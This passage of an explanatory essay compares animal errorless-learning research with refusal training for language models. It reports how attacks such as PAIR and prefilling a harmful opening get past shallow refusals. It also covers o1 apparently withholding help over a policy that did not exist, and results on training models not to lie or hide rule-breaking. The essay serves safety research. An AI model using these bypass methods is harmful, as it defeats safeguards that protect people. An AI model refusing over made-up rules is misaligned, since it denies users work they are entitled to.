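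The errors in this theory are also misclassified requests, not harmful answers. A model could misclassify 15.9 per cent of its training requests without writing anything harmful, for instance if it only labelled each request or if it learned by imitating refusals. Some of the misclassified requests would be benign ones that it took for harmful.

In reinforcement learning on sampled answers, however, the errors would be harmful answers. With the rewards from the earlier example of 16 sampled answers, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a refusal, so it is greatest when p is one half. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) develops a theory that links the speed of this kind of training to the model's accuracy on each problem. *Learning from Failures* (2026) applies the idea by returning mainly to prompts that the model gets right some of the time. Both papers concern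 reasoning problems, where a wrong answer does almost no harm. Choosing prompts this way when training refusals would favor requests that the model is still quite likely to comply with, so the model would write more harmful answers during training.

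## Giving the model the rule in its prompt, then removing the prompt

A trainer can also keep the task at its final difficulty and help the learner with a prompt, as Terrace did with the colours behind his two lines. Behaviourists call the gradual withdrawal of this help "prompt fading". A language model's prompt is the text it receives before answering. A developer can put help in that text, such as a written policy on which requests to refuse, and later remove it.

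### Weakening or delaying the help

*Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism* (2026) describes teaching 12 children to point at things they wanted. Each child started with the least intrusive help that produced a correct point three times in a row. Ten children needed full physical guidance, and the other two only needed to see the gesture. The experimenters then weakened the help in steps.

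Another option is to keep the help at full strength but delay it. Paul Touchette introduced this delayed-cue procedure in 1971 with three learners who had severe intellectual disabilities. They already knew to press a red key and not a white one. Touchette put a different black figure on each key and at first lit the correct key red immediately. After each correct response, the red light came on half a second later on the next trial, and after each error, half a second sooner. Only the figures distinguished the keys before the light came on, so a learner who consistently pressed the correct key early must have been using the figures. All three began to do so, with few or no errors.

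Delayed help is now common in teaching. *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands* (2026), a review of methods for teaching people to make requests, found it in 68.2 per cent of applications of one widely used method. Teachers can also shorten the delay again. In *Acquisition of Incidental Bidirectional Naming* (2025), the delay grew from zero to six seconds, but a learner who still did not respond after six seconds got immediate help again.

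The main risk is prompt dependence, in which the right response disappears when the help is removed. A learner in Touchette's procedure could wait for the red light on every trial, make no errors, and never learn the figures. *A Note on Transfer of Stimulus Control in the Delayed-Cue Procedure* (Glat, Gould and colleagues, 1994) describes a learner with whom the procedure failed at first. Its subtitle indicates that it helped to have the learner make a different visible response to each stimulus.

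### Training the model to answer without its instructions

The closest counterpart for language models is context distillation. The developer puts instructions in the prompt, collects the model's answers, and fine-tunes the model to give the same answers without the instructions.

Let c be the instructions, x a request and y an answer. The answers come from the original model with the instructions in view, which gives each one a probability p₀(y | c, x). Fine-tuning then reduces

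L = −log p(y | x)

averaged over those answers. This is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, and it is lowest when

p(y | x) = p₀(y | c, x)

for every request and answer. A perfectly trained model would therefore behave without the instructions exactly as the original did with them, including any mistakes. If the original still complied with a harmful request 10 per cent of the time, so would the new model.

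Developers therefore usually filter the answers first. Suppose a share h of the answers are harmful, and the filter misses a share m of those and keeps a share k of the acceptable ones. The harmful share of the training data is then

hm / (hm + (1 − h)k)

With invented values of 10 per cent for h, 5 per cent for m and 80 per cent for k, this comes to about 0.7 per cent.

### One request through deliberative alignment

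*Deliberative alignment* (2024) applied this idea to refusals in OpenAI's o-series models, which write out a chain of thought (a passage of reasoning) before they answer. The models learn to recall the policy and reason from it. Constitutional AI, by contrast, uses written principles to produce or judge answers but never trains the model on the principles themselves.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. If a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi network, that model would probably explain how to break in, so this is another late start in Terrace's sense.

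OpenAI then adds the relevant part of its safety policy to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. For the wifi request, this would be the part on illegal activity. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. OpenAI does not publish its full instructions for this step, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, print the ones they used in their version. These tell the model to cite the relevant rules and to treat the policies "as your memory, not as input from the user", so the reasoning still makes sense after the policy is removed.

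Suppose the model writes four answers. In two, it identifies the rule against helping with crime and refuses. In the third, it refuses for an irrelevant reason. In the fourth, it cites the right rule but concludes that the user must be testing their own security and gives the instructions. A judge, another model with access to the policy, scores all four. If the judge works properly, it keeps only the first two.

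OpenAI next deletes the policy from the surviving examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it learns to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the wifi request alone. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model answers more requests without the policy, and the judge, which still has the policy, supplies the reward.

The model can therefore write harmful answers at two points, when OpenAI collects the examples and during reinforcement learning. The filter removes those it catches at the first point, so the model never trains on them. A harmful answer at the second point becomes part of training and earns a low reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a later version that OpenAI used for GPT-5, with the reward

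reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, so an answer that clearly violates the policy earns nothing, however helpful it is.

The filter can also remove the requests the model handles worst. If the model complied with the wifi request in all four answers, the filter would discard them all, and fine-tuning would include no example of the right response to that request. A teacher would normally give more help to a pupil who had failed even with help.

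### How well it worked for OpenAI

In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without a chain of thought.

| Test | Desired result | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | Safe answer | 99% | 100% |
| Difficult harmful requests | Safe answer | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations with real users | Safe answer | 94.5% | 98% |
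| Benign requests that look harmful (XSTest) | Request answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images | Safe answer | 99% | 96% |
| Benign requests with images | Request answered | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 was safer than GPT-4o and refused slightly fewer benign requests, so it did not get safer just by refusing more. On images, it gave a few more unsafe answers but refused far fewer benign requests. The comparison cannot show how much of this came from deliberative alignment, because o1 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, including its training in reasoning.

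Once the policy is removed from the prompt, the model can also recall it incorrectly. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, an early version of o1, and found 91 in which the model had withheld information because of a policy that did not exist. OpenAI also gives an example in which o1 refused a user's request for a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that admissions offices regard such help as cheating and concluded that it was not allowed to provide it. These false refusals were rare, but a model might avoid them if it could look up the actual policy.

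### When the policy does not secure the right answer

Prompt fading depends on the prompt working in the first place. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detailed safety policy works for open models and found that it depends on the model. They compared Llama-3-8B, which does not reason before answering, with Deepthought-8B, which does. The table shows how often each gave harmful answers to direct requests and under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds.

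| Treatment | Llama, direct | Llama, PAIR | Deepthought, direct | Deepthought, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 44.4% | 6.2% | 84.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 2.6% | 78.3% | 1.6% | 55.8% |
| Fine-tuned on answers written with the policy, then tested without it | 1.8% | 38.0% | 2.9% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuned on a stock refusal | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 51.4% |

The policy made Llama considerably less safe. Without it, Llama refused a question about the techniques of professional hitmen. When given the policy, it wrote an analysis concluding that the question broke none of the listed rules, and began to answer. For this model, the policy wasn't a prompt in the behaviourist's sense, because it did not produce the right response.

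Deepthought did benefit from the policy, so its results give a rough measure of prompt dependence. After the policy was removed, fine-tuning preserved about 72 per cent of the improvement on direct requests, but only about 14 per cent under attack. The improvement seems to depend partly on having the policy in the prompt, but there are other possible explanations. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on only 500 examples, none of which used the PAIR attack. The policy in the prompt also covered every category of harm, whereas the model had written each training answer with the policy for a single category.

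Fine-tuning on a stock refusal gave the lowest rates of harmful answers in the table, but it also made the models refuse many more benign requests. Fine-tuning on policy-based reasoning also increased false refusals, but much less than leaving the full policy in the prompt did. This is a reason to remove the policy from the prompt even if including it every time would be practical.

The filter also discarded most of the answers. The judge kept 603 of the 5,509 answers Llama wrote with the policy in view, and 1,489 of Deepthought's 3,509. It rejected weak reasoning as well as harmful answers, so these figures do not give the rate of harmful answers. The losses were uneven across subjects. Of the 603 answers kept for Llama, 353 concerned privacy, while the judge kept only 4 of 215 on suicide and self-harm and 1 of 135 on weapons of mass destruction. Jin and colleagues limited each category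 to 50 answers and sampled with repetition to reach 500, so Llama trained on at most 257 different answers. A developer who filtered this way would need to check that the most dangerous subjects were still well represented.

A shorter prompt that replaced the detailed rules with a brief principle and some example cases usually worked better. Fine-tuning Llama on answers written with this prompt lowered PAIR's success rate to 30.5 per cent. Jin and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning with the same kind of prompt but no filter. The model lost a point for complying with a harmful request, got nothing for a bare refusal, and gained a point for a refusal with reasons. PAIR's success rate fell further, to 20.4 per cent. The model also answered 89.1 per cent of the benign requests in XSTest, compared with 85.2 per cent after fine-tuning and 88.0 per cent before any training.

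The method that let the model write harmful answers and penalised them thus gave the better result. The comparison gives no sign that these errors did damage, but they may not be what helped, because the two methods differ in several other ways, including a term that kept the reinforcement-learning model close to the original.

### What remains of the old behaviour

Pathmanathan and Huang looked more closely at what a model keeps from before its training. They had seven reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, write answers as teachers with the policy in their prompts. They then trained six student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the filtered answers without the policy. Even with the policy, the teachers wrote some harmful answers, though the larger teachers wrote fewer. A student's safety did not depend simply on how safe its teacher was.

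The students often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same harmful request. When the researchers sampled eight answers per request, many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer in a single sample got safe ones more than half the time. The researchers also used cosine similarity to compare a student's internal activity at the end of each answer with that of the same model before training. The two were more alike when the answer was unsafe. The original behaviour seems to have survived alongside the new one.

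They used this to pick, from the eight answers, the one for which the student least resembled its earlier version. Averaged over the combinations of teacher and student, this cut attack success by 28 to 35 per cent on three sets of harmful requests. After reinforcement learning it still cut attack success by 22 to 48 per cent, so that stage had not eliminated the old behaviour either. The selection also lowered scores on maths and general knowledge by roughly 5 to 11 per cent.

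One weakness is that the same safety classifier filtered the training answers, supplied the reward and judged the final results. If it regularly mistook some kind of harmful answer for a safe one, the students could have learned to give that answer without the tests showing it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) offers some support for the results from a different setting, where training o3 and o4-mini not to lie or hide rule-breaking also greatly reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it.

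The student models only partly resemble pupils who depend on prompts. Such pupils have not learned to respond without prompts, whereas the models usually could refuse without the policy but did not do so reliably. Terrace's birds also had the advantage of little practice at the wrong response, while the student models had all been through ordinary training as assistants before they saw any policy-based answers.

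### Removing the policy all at once

In all these experiments, the full policy is in the prompt while the model writes the example answers and is removed in one step before the model trains on them. Terrace's birds made errors when he switched abruptly from colours to lines, so a behaviourist might expect the model to make errors too.

After the colours vanished, the bird had to choose whether to peck, but the model only imitates example answers during fine-tuning. Removing the prompt abruptly therefore can't produce harmful answers during fine-tuning, although it could still leave the model less reliable afterwards.

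A developer could remove the policy gradually by shortening it over the course of fine-tuning, or by including it in a shrinking share of the examples. *Transfer of Stimulus Control By Temporal Fading* (Steele, 1977) varied how quickly the delay grew in a procedure like Touchette's. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Pathmanathan and Huang varied how quickly they removed the policy, so their experiments cannot show whether gradual removal makes refusals more reliable. It may not help much with imitation, because while the policy is in the prompt, the model can predict the right answer by reading it, much as Terrace's birds could get every trial right by colour alone. The model would still have to learn mostly from the examples without the policy.

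Gradual removal seems more promising in reinforcement learning, where the model chooses its own answers. The policy could appear in every prompt at first and then in fewer and fewer of them. At the rates Jin and colleagues measured for direct requests, an untrained Deepthought would write about 6,200 harmful answers in 100,000 attempts without the policy and about 1,600 with it. The trainer could also copy Touchette more closely by testing the model without the policy at intervals and restoring the policy whenever harmful answers increased. Gradual removal would only make sense for a model that the policy helps. In the same number of attempts, Llama would write about 640 harmful answers without the policy and 2,560 with it.

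## What a learner knows about requests it has never answered

A pigeon that learned without errors and one that pecked the green key (S−) 3,000 times before giving up both leave the key alone, but they may have learned different things. Brown (1966) asked whether an animal that does not respond to S− is under the active control of S−, or whether responding has merely stopped generalizing to S− from S+. Control is inhibitory if S− suppresses the response; otherwise the response is simply absent.

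A bird pecks only when its tendency to peck, E(s) − I(s), is above zero, so neither a bird with a tendency of 0 nor one with a tendency of −5 pecks. But if something adds 4 to both tendencies, only the first bird starts pecking.

Similarly, a language model that refuses every harmful request may do so because training suppressed the harmful answer, or because it only learned to begin its replies differently. In the second case, it would still give the harmful answer if something got it past the beginning of the reply.

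### Gradients, peak shift and contrast

Experimenters test for inhibition by varying the stimulus and plotting how often the animal responds, which gives a generalisation gradient. Staddon's textbook chapter *Stimulus Control and Performance* describes an experiment in which one group of pigeons had a vertical line as S+ and a blank key as S−, and another group had the reverse. The experimenters then tilted the line by various amounts. As the line moved away from vertical, the first group pecked less and the second group pecked more. The second group's gradient was therefore lowest at S−, which is the usual sign of inhibitory control.

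If S+ and S− are similar, the two kinds of gradient overlap. In Hanson's 1959 experiment, S+ was a green light of 550 nanometres (nm) and S− was a yellower light of 570 nm. Birds trained only on S+ pecked most at 550 nm, while birds trained on both pecked most at about 540 nm, a colour that had never earned them food. This movement of the strongest response away from S− is called peak shift.

Subtraction can produce it. Suppose, with invented strengths, that

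E(s) = 10 exp(−(s − 550)²/800) and I(s) = 6 exp(−(s − 570)²/800)

| Wavelength | Excitation | Inhibition | Tendency to peck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 nm | 6.1 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| 540 nm | 8.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 550 nm (S+) | 10.0 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 560 nm | 8.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 570 nm (S−) | 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Inhibition from S− reduces responding more at S+ than at 540 nm, so the peak moves. The subtraction also lowers the peak from 10 to about 7, but Hanson's birds pecked faster at their new peak than birds trained only on S+ pecked at theirs.

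The extra pecking is an example of behavioural contrast. George Reynolds had pigeons peck a key that alternated between red and green every minute, with food available at the same rate during both colours. When he stopped providing food during green, the birds pecked less at green and considerably more at red, although the food rate during red had not changed.

Staddon explains contrast as competition for time. A hungry pigeon also paces and turns, and if it can do more of this while the key is green, it has more time to peck when the key is red. In one experiment, rats with a running wheel showed much more contrast than rats without one, and were better at not pressing the lever when pressing earned nothing. Reynolds found no contrast when he fed birds for going six seconds without a peck, even though this stopped them from pecking in that period. So a drop in responding is not enough to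 cause contrast, and the loss of food seems to matter more.

### Terrace's claim that S− stays neutral

Terrace argued that these effects depend on errors. He reported that birds trained without errors showed no contrast (1963) and no peak shift (1964). In 1966 he reported that their gradients around S− were flat, while those of birds that had made errors showed a dip. He concluded that after errorless training S− is neutral and the bird has not learned to suppress anything. According to Staddon, the errorless birds turned away from the key as soon as S+ went off, which may be why S− never came to control any particular behaviour.

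Terrace also attributed the emotional behaviour of the birds trained with errors to the frustration of pecking without reward. If he was right on both points, errorless training would spare the learner some distress but would not teach it to inhibit the response.

Karpicke and Hearst (1975), in *Inhibitory Control and Errorless Discrimination Learning*, suspected that the gradients were flat because of how Terrace tested his birds. He gave them no food during the test, and they hardly pecked at anything. Suppose a bird's tendency to peck is −6 at S−, −4 at a similar colour and −2 at a less similar one. The bird pecks at none of them, so the gradient looks flat. This is a floor effect, in which a measure cannot go low enough to register a difference. Adding 8 to each tendency gives 2, 4 and 6, and the gradient then shows a dip at S−.

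Karpicke and Hearst therefore gave their birds occasional food for pecking during the test. Most of the errorless birds then pecked least at the colour that had been S−. Karpicke and Hearst had designed their procedure using unpublished details that Terrace sent them about his, so careless copying is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

Rilling and colleagues (1975), in *Inhibitory stimulus control following errorless discrimination learning*, compared tests with and without food. Their pigeons first learned, with few errors, to peck a green key and not a key with a vertical or horizontal line. Two groups then earned food for pecking at lines of any tilt, and both pecked least at the tilt they had learned not to peck. A third group got no food during its test and pecked at a fairly even rate across tilts. Control birds that had never learned the discrimination pecked more at every tilt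 than the comparable trained birds did, so the line had come to inhibit pecking and was not merely unfamiliar.

These results make it hard to argue that S− is neutral after errorless training. Karpicke and Hearst proposed that S− becomes inhibitory because it reliably signals the absence of food. A bird can learn this without pecking, just by seeing the key and not being fed.

### Aggression and contrast without errors

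Avoiding errors did not prevent the side effects either. In *Extinction-induced aggression during errorless discrimination learning* (1973), Rilling and colleagues trained pigeons in a chamber that also held a second, restrained pigeon. Pecking a green key brought food, while pecking a dark key, presented for gradually longer periods, did not. Most of the birds learned this without errors. Yet every bird attacked the restrained pigeon during the dark periods more often than it had before training, and the attacks did not decline over 45 sessions. The attacks almost stopped when the experimenters also stopped giving food during the green periods. The birds seem to have been reacting to the interruption of food, which happens whether or not they peck the dark key.

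Terrace later changed his account of contrast. In *On the nature of non-responding in discrimination learning with and without errors* (1974), he reported an experiment with people in which he recorded "active non-responding", movements during S− in the opposite direction to the rewarded one. People made these movements most often soon after discrimination training began, and later almost stopped making them. The size of the contrast effect depended on how often people made these movements and had no systematic relation to their number of errors. Terrace suggested that the movements helped people avoid the frustration of responding without reward.

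Kodera and colleagues (1976), in *Procedural antecedents of behavioral contrast*, agreed that the number of errors was not the cause, but found that pigeons reliably showed contrast even after errorless training. The amount of contrast depended on how long a bird had practised on S+ beforehand and how abruptly S− appeared. Those are Terrace's two conditions, so his original procedure may well have reduced contrast, though not by preventing errors. Contrast was also weaker when the S+ periods lasted three minutes instead of one. Terrace used three-minute periods, which might help explain why he saw no contrast.

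It is doubtful whether any of this applies to language models. In the pigeon experiments, the birds got no food during S− whatever they did, while a trainer normally rewards a model for refusing a harmful request. That is closer to Reynolds feeding his birds for not pecking, which produced no contrast. Reinforcement learning on groups of sampled answers also compares each answer only with other answers to the same request, so low rewards on one kind of request have no obvious way to change how the model answers other kinds. No one appears to have tested this.

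### When the rule changes

Another way to find out what an animal has learned about S− is to reverse the rule, so that pecking the old S− brings food and pecking the old S+ brings nothing. Marsh and Johnson (1968), in *Discrimination reversal following learning without "errors"*, did this with pigeons they had trained by Terrace's procedure. The birds stopped pecking the old S+ at about the same rate as a control group. But most of them failed to learn the new rule, because in five days they never pecked the old S− and so could not find out that it now brought food.

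The result shows that good performance under one rule can prevent a learner from discovering the next. It does not show why the birds did not peck green, since an inhibited bird and a bird that had never thought of pecking green would both miss the food.

Later evidence is weaker. *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning* concludes that errorless training slows the return of responding to S−, but each group had only three birds. Most of them responded at about the same rate regardless of training, and the conclusion depends on one early-progressive bird that needed much longer. In the 2011 timing experiment, the errorless and trial-and-error groups adapted equally well to a reversal. Those birds pecked one of two keys on every trial, so they were bound to notice that the food had moved.

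A trainer can also teach the reversal gradually. Schusterman (1966), in *Serial discrimination-reversal learning with and without errors by the California sea lion*, trained one sea lion to choose between a larger and a smaller circle, and reversed which circle earned a fish. With a faded cue, the animal learned the reversals almost without errors.

### Revising a refusal policy

Developers change their minds about what a model should refuse. Suppose a model has learned to refuse all questions about picking locks, and the developer now wants it to answer them. If the developer only changes the grader used in reinforcement learning, the model can be in the same position as Marsh and Johnson's pigeons, because it never writes an answer that the grader could reward.

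If the model answers a given request with probability p, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, and 16 attempts at each of 500 lock-picking questions, the chance that the run contains at least one answer to reward is about 55 per cent. Even if one appears, it affects only its own group of 16, and the model learns nothing about answering from the other 499 groups.

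A stricter policy is much easier to teach this way because the model already answers the requests it newly prohibits, so the grader can penalise those answers from the first batch.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because the developer supplies the right response, so the model does not have to produce it by chance. If the first word of an example answer currently has a probability of 0.0001, the gradient for that word is 0.0001 − 1, which is close to the largest magnitude the loss can give. A few examples of newly permitted answers before reinforcement learning should therefore be enough for the model to start giving such answers, though it may also start answering related requests that the policy still forbids.

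The risk is greatest when a developer relies on reward alone or tests a revised model only on requests it should refuse. A model that had not learned the new policy would get a perfect score on such a test.

### Refusals a few words deep

Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap within a single answer. A model that always starts with "I cannot" gets no practice at handling a reply that starts differently.

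Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested models that had only been pretrained. Starting the models' answers for them with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for the pretrained Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma-7B. Both models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so later training had little to add beyond the opening words.

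To locate the effect of safety training, they stepped through harmful answers written by another model. At each position they compared the token probabilities p of the safety-trained model with the probabilities q of its pretrained version, using

Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero where the two models agree. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

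The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(opening) × p(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a pretrained model opens a harmful answer with probability 0.6 and, given that opening, finishes the answer with probability 0.9. If training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the probability that the model produces the whole answer falls to 0.0009. But if something else supplies the opening, the model still finishes the answer with probability 0.9.

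Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the start of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote the opening itself, but it did so 42.1 per cent of the time when supplied with 5 tokens and 57.0 per cent when supplied with 40. The ordinary test had a floor effect much like Terrace's, because a model with deeply suppressed harmful answers and one with only a habit of apologising would both have scored close to zero.

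Qi and colleagues trace the weakness to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the example refusals start at the first word, because people do not naturally write half a harmful answer and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on what it writes, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it is rarely penalized for what it would have written after a different opening. They note a connection with exploration, the problem of getting a learner to try enough different actions to learn their results, but leave it to later work.

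Shallow refusals are also easy to remove. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six training steps, with the largest changes at the first few tokens. This follows from the gradient formula, because the model assigns those tokens the lowest probability. Fine-tuning on harmful examples with a loss that penalised large changes to the first five tokens left the rate at 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent with the ordinary loss.

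The model may still recognise a harmful answer while it is writing one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the model's internal activity at that point. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and it did so better as the answer grew longer. The activity at the last ordinary word was much less informative. In these models, then, the ability to tell the two apart lasted further into an answer than the tendency to refuse.

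### Practising a refusal partway through

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model saw only the request and learned to refuse as usual. The other half, it also saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there. They mixed in ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it from changing in other ways.

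After this training, attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer succeeded 2.8 to 4.5 per cent of the time. Two other kinds of attack, which try to steer the model away from its usual first words without supplying an opening, also became less effective but still sometimes worked. The model's answers to ordinary requests were almost as good as before.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, extended the idea in a method they call DeRTa, short for decoupled refusal training. They started with pretrained models and 60,000 examples of helpful answers, and added 3,000 harmful requests. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a refusal for each one. A small Llama model that they had deliberately tuned to misbehave wrote a harmful answer. For a request q, refusal r and harmful answer h, the loss is

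L = −log p(r | q, h_<k) − Σ_t log p("sorry" | q, h_<t)

The first term trains the model to give the full refusal after a harmful opening of random length k. The second trains it to say "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. With a 200-token answer, the second term therefore trains the model to break off at 200 points, while the first does so at only one. Neither term trains the model to predict the harmful text, which serves only as context.

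Yuan and colleagues tested the models on six kinds of attack, some of which disguise the request as a different task so that its purpose becomes clear only as the model writes. The attacks' average success rate fell from 79.1 per cent after ordinary refusal training to 8.7 per cent with the method for a Mistral model, and from 70.6 to 8.8 per cent for LLaMA3-70B. Helpfulness scores hardly changed. They also trained LLaMA3-70B with each part of the method alone, and with DPO on the same requests and answers.

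| Training for LLaMA3-70B | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 70.6% |
| DPO on refusals and harmful answers | 60.9% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 47.3% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 14.6% |
| Both parts of DeRTa | 8.8% |

DPO used the same harmful text and achieved fairly little, so harmful text in training cannot explain the difference. The models needed to practise refusing at points they would not have reached by themselves. Preference training can also affect later parts of an answer than it did here. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, Staged-Competence suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens.

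A model trained this way might give part of the harmful answer before it apologises. To check, Yuan and colleagues counted any harmful step as a successful attack. This raised the average success rate for LLaMA3-70B only from 8.8 to 9.5 per cent, so the model nearly always broke off before it had written anything useful.

DeRTa is errorless only in that the learner produces no harmful answers during training. The training data still contains harmful text, which someone has to generate with a model that will write it. A trainer can start a language model partway through a harmful answer and teach it to stop, but no trainer can put a pigeon halfway through a mistaken peck and reward it for stopping. This gives developers who want robust refusals a good reason to let the model read harmful answers written by others, provided it does not learn to imitate them. Both experiments used models that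 are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### Refusals that spread to benign requests

DeRTa made refusals sturdier, but it also made LLaMA3-70B refuse more benign requests. The model refused 18.8 per cent of the benign requests in XSTest after ordinary refusal training and 64.0 per cent after DeRTa. Adding 200 examples from XSTest to the training data reduced false refusals to 18.0 per cent, while average attack success rose from 8.8 to 13.2 per cent. The researchers tested on the remaining XSTest requests, which are much like the 200 used in training, so the improvement might be smaller on benign requests from another source.

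Refusal training might produce peak shift, though this is untested. In the numerical example, 540 and 560 nm are equally far from S+, but inhibition reduces the tendency to peck by 22 per cent at 540 nm and by 60 per cent at 560 nm, which is nearer to S−. Refusal training might likewise make a model most reluctant to answer the benign requests closest to harmful ones, and most willing to answer requests further from the boundary than any benign example it had trained on. A developer could test this by ranking benign requests by their similarity to harmful ones and measuring how likely the model is to answer each, before and after refusal training.

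False refusals near the boundary would not be enough to establish the resemblance, because they could have other causes, such as a model reacting to particular words. Learners also don't always show peak shift. Livesey and McLaren (2009) note that most experiments in which people sort simple stimuli into categories have not produced it. Instead, people's responses kept getting stronger as the stimulus moved away from the boundary. They may be following a rule such as "the greener ones go on the left", and a language model could do the same.

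## When the learner follows the wrong cue

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program is probably reacting to the word "kill". The word is a fairly good guide in easy cases, since someone who asks how to kill a neighbour usually means harm. A learner that starts with easy cases can therefore get all of them right by relying on a cue that fails in harder ones.

Fading can also teach the learner to follow the wrong cue. Terrace's pigeons switched from following colours to following lines, and Sidman and Stoddard's children from brightness to shape, with few errors. Other learners have responded correctly only while the easy cue was present.

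### Brightness instead of size

In *Control by stimulus features during fading*, Doran and Holland (1979) gave 16 children four problems in a row. In each problem, the children had to tell circles of two sizes apart. At first the circles also differed in brightness, and the experimenters gradually removed that difference.

After every ten trials, the experimenters showed two test circles to find out which feature a child was using. One was the same size as the correct circle but had a different brightness. The other had the right brightness but the wrong size, so a child who went by brightness alone would treat it as correct.

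The children whose first problem had a small difference in size failed to learn it, while those who began with a large difference learned it and later learned the small one too. The test circles showed that fading worked when size had begun to influence a child's choices while the brightness difference was still visible. A child guided by brightness alone until the end had no basis for choosing once that difference was gone.

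As with Terrace's coloured lines, the problem cannot be detected by counting errors until late in training, but the test circles could reveal it after ten trials.

Small steps do not always prevent this failure. In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained four pigeons to sort ultrasound videos of human hearts into normal and abnormal. A red overlay covered the left ventricle, the chamber whose contractions distinguish the two. All four birds learned the task, but without the overlay they classified most videos as normal and did worse than chance on the abnormal ones.

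The researchers then faded the overlay, making it 10 percentage points fainter each time a bird scored at least 70 per cent for three days in a row. Only one bird reached videos with no overlay, and it never met the standard on them. The 12 people who learned with the overlay and then took a test without it did better, and stayed above chance.

The birds also gave the same answer to nearly everything when the cue disappeared, so their mistakes were mostly of one kind. A language model that had relied on alarming words might similarly treat every request without them as benign, though this comparison is untested.

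### Exaggerating the feature that matters

A trainer can make a hard discrimination easier by adding a cue, as Doran and Holland did with brightness, or by exaggerating the feature that the learner must eventually use. Researchers have called both methods fading, but some call the second "stimulus shaping."

*Two Methods of Stimulus Fading Applied to a Simultaneous Flicker Rate Discrimination in Pigeons* (Ploog and Williams, 1995) compared two ways of teaching pigeons to distinguish two flickering lights, S+ and S−. Each flash lasted 88 milliseconds, but the gap between flashes was 110 milliseconds for S+ and 88 for S−. One method added colours that the birds already knew how to respond to, then faded them out. The other started with a gap of 1,770 milliseconds for S+ and gradually shortened it.

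The birds with the added colours made the fewest errors in training, but they learned the flicker discrimination no faster than birds trained by trial and error. Only the exaggerated flicker sped up learning. The method that best prevented errors was therefore not the one that taught the birds the most, which is awkward for errorless training in general.

Pashler and Mozer (2012) point out in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?* that adding a known cue is the same procedure as blocking, a well-known way to slow learning. If an animal has already learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

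Studies of children mostly favour exaggeration too. Schreibman (1975), in *Effects of within-stimulus and extra-stimulus prompting*, found that autistic children always failed when the prompt was an added cue and usually learned when it exaggerated the relevant feature. This held for both sounds and pictures. However, most of Sidman and Stoddard's children learned with brightness as the added cue, so added cues don't always fail.

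Unsuccessful early training may also make later learning harder. Schilmoeller and colleagues (1979), in *Conditional discrimination after errorless and trial-and-error training*, taught children a task in which the right choice depended on a second stimulus. More children learned it by shaping than by fading or trial and error. The experimenters then tried a different method with the children who had failed. Those who had begun with fading or trial and error were less likely to learn, even when they switched to shaping. Selection may explain part of this, since only children who had already failed got a second method.

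Exaggeration does not help with every task. Pashler and Mozer's experiments included a task with demons, the horned cartoon creatures mentioned earlier, and a simpler task with tones. Students got feedback during training but not in the final test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in that test.

| Task | Trained with exaggerated differences | Trained at final difficulty |
|---|---|---|
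| Long and short tones | 67.8% | 66.1% |
| Demons, small difference in horn height | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| Demons, larger difference in horn height | 97.8% | 67.1% |
| Demons, small difference, students told halfway that horns mattered | 69.5% | 75.1% |

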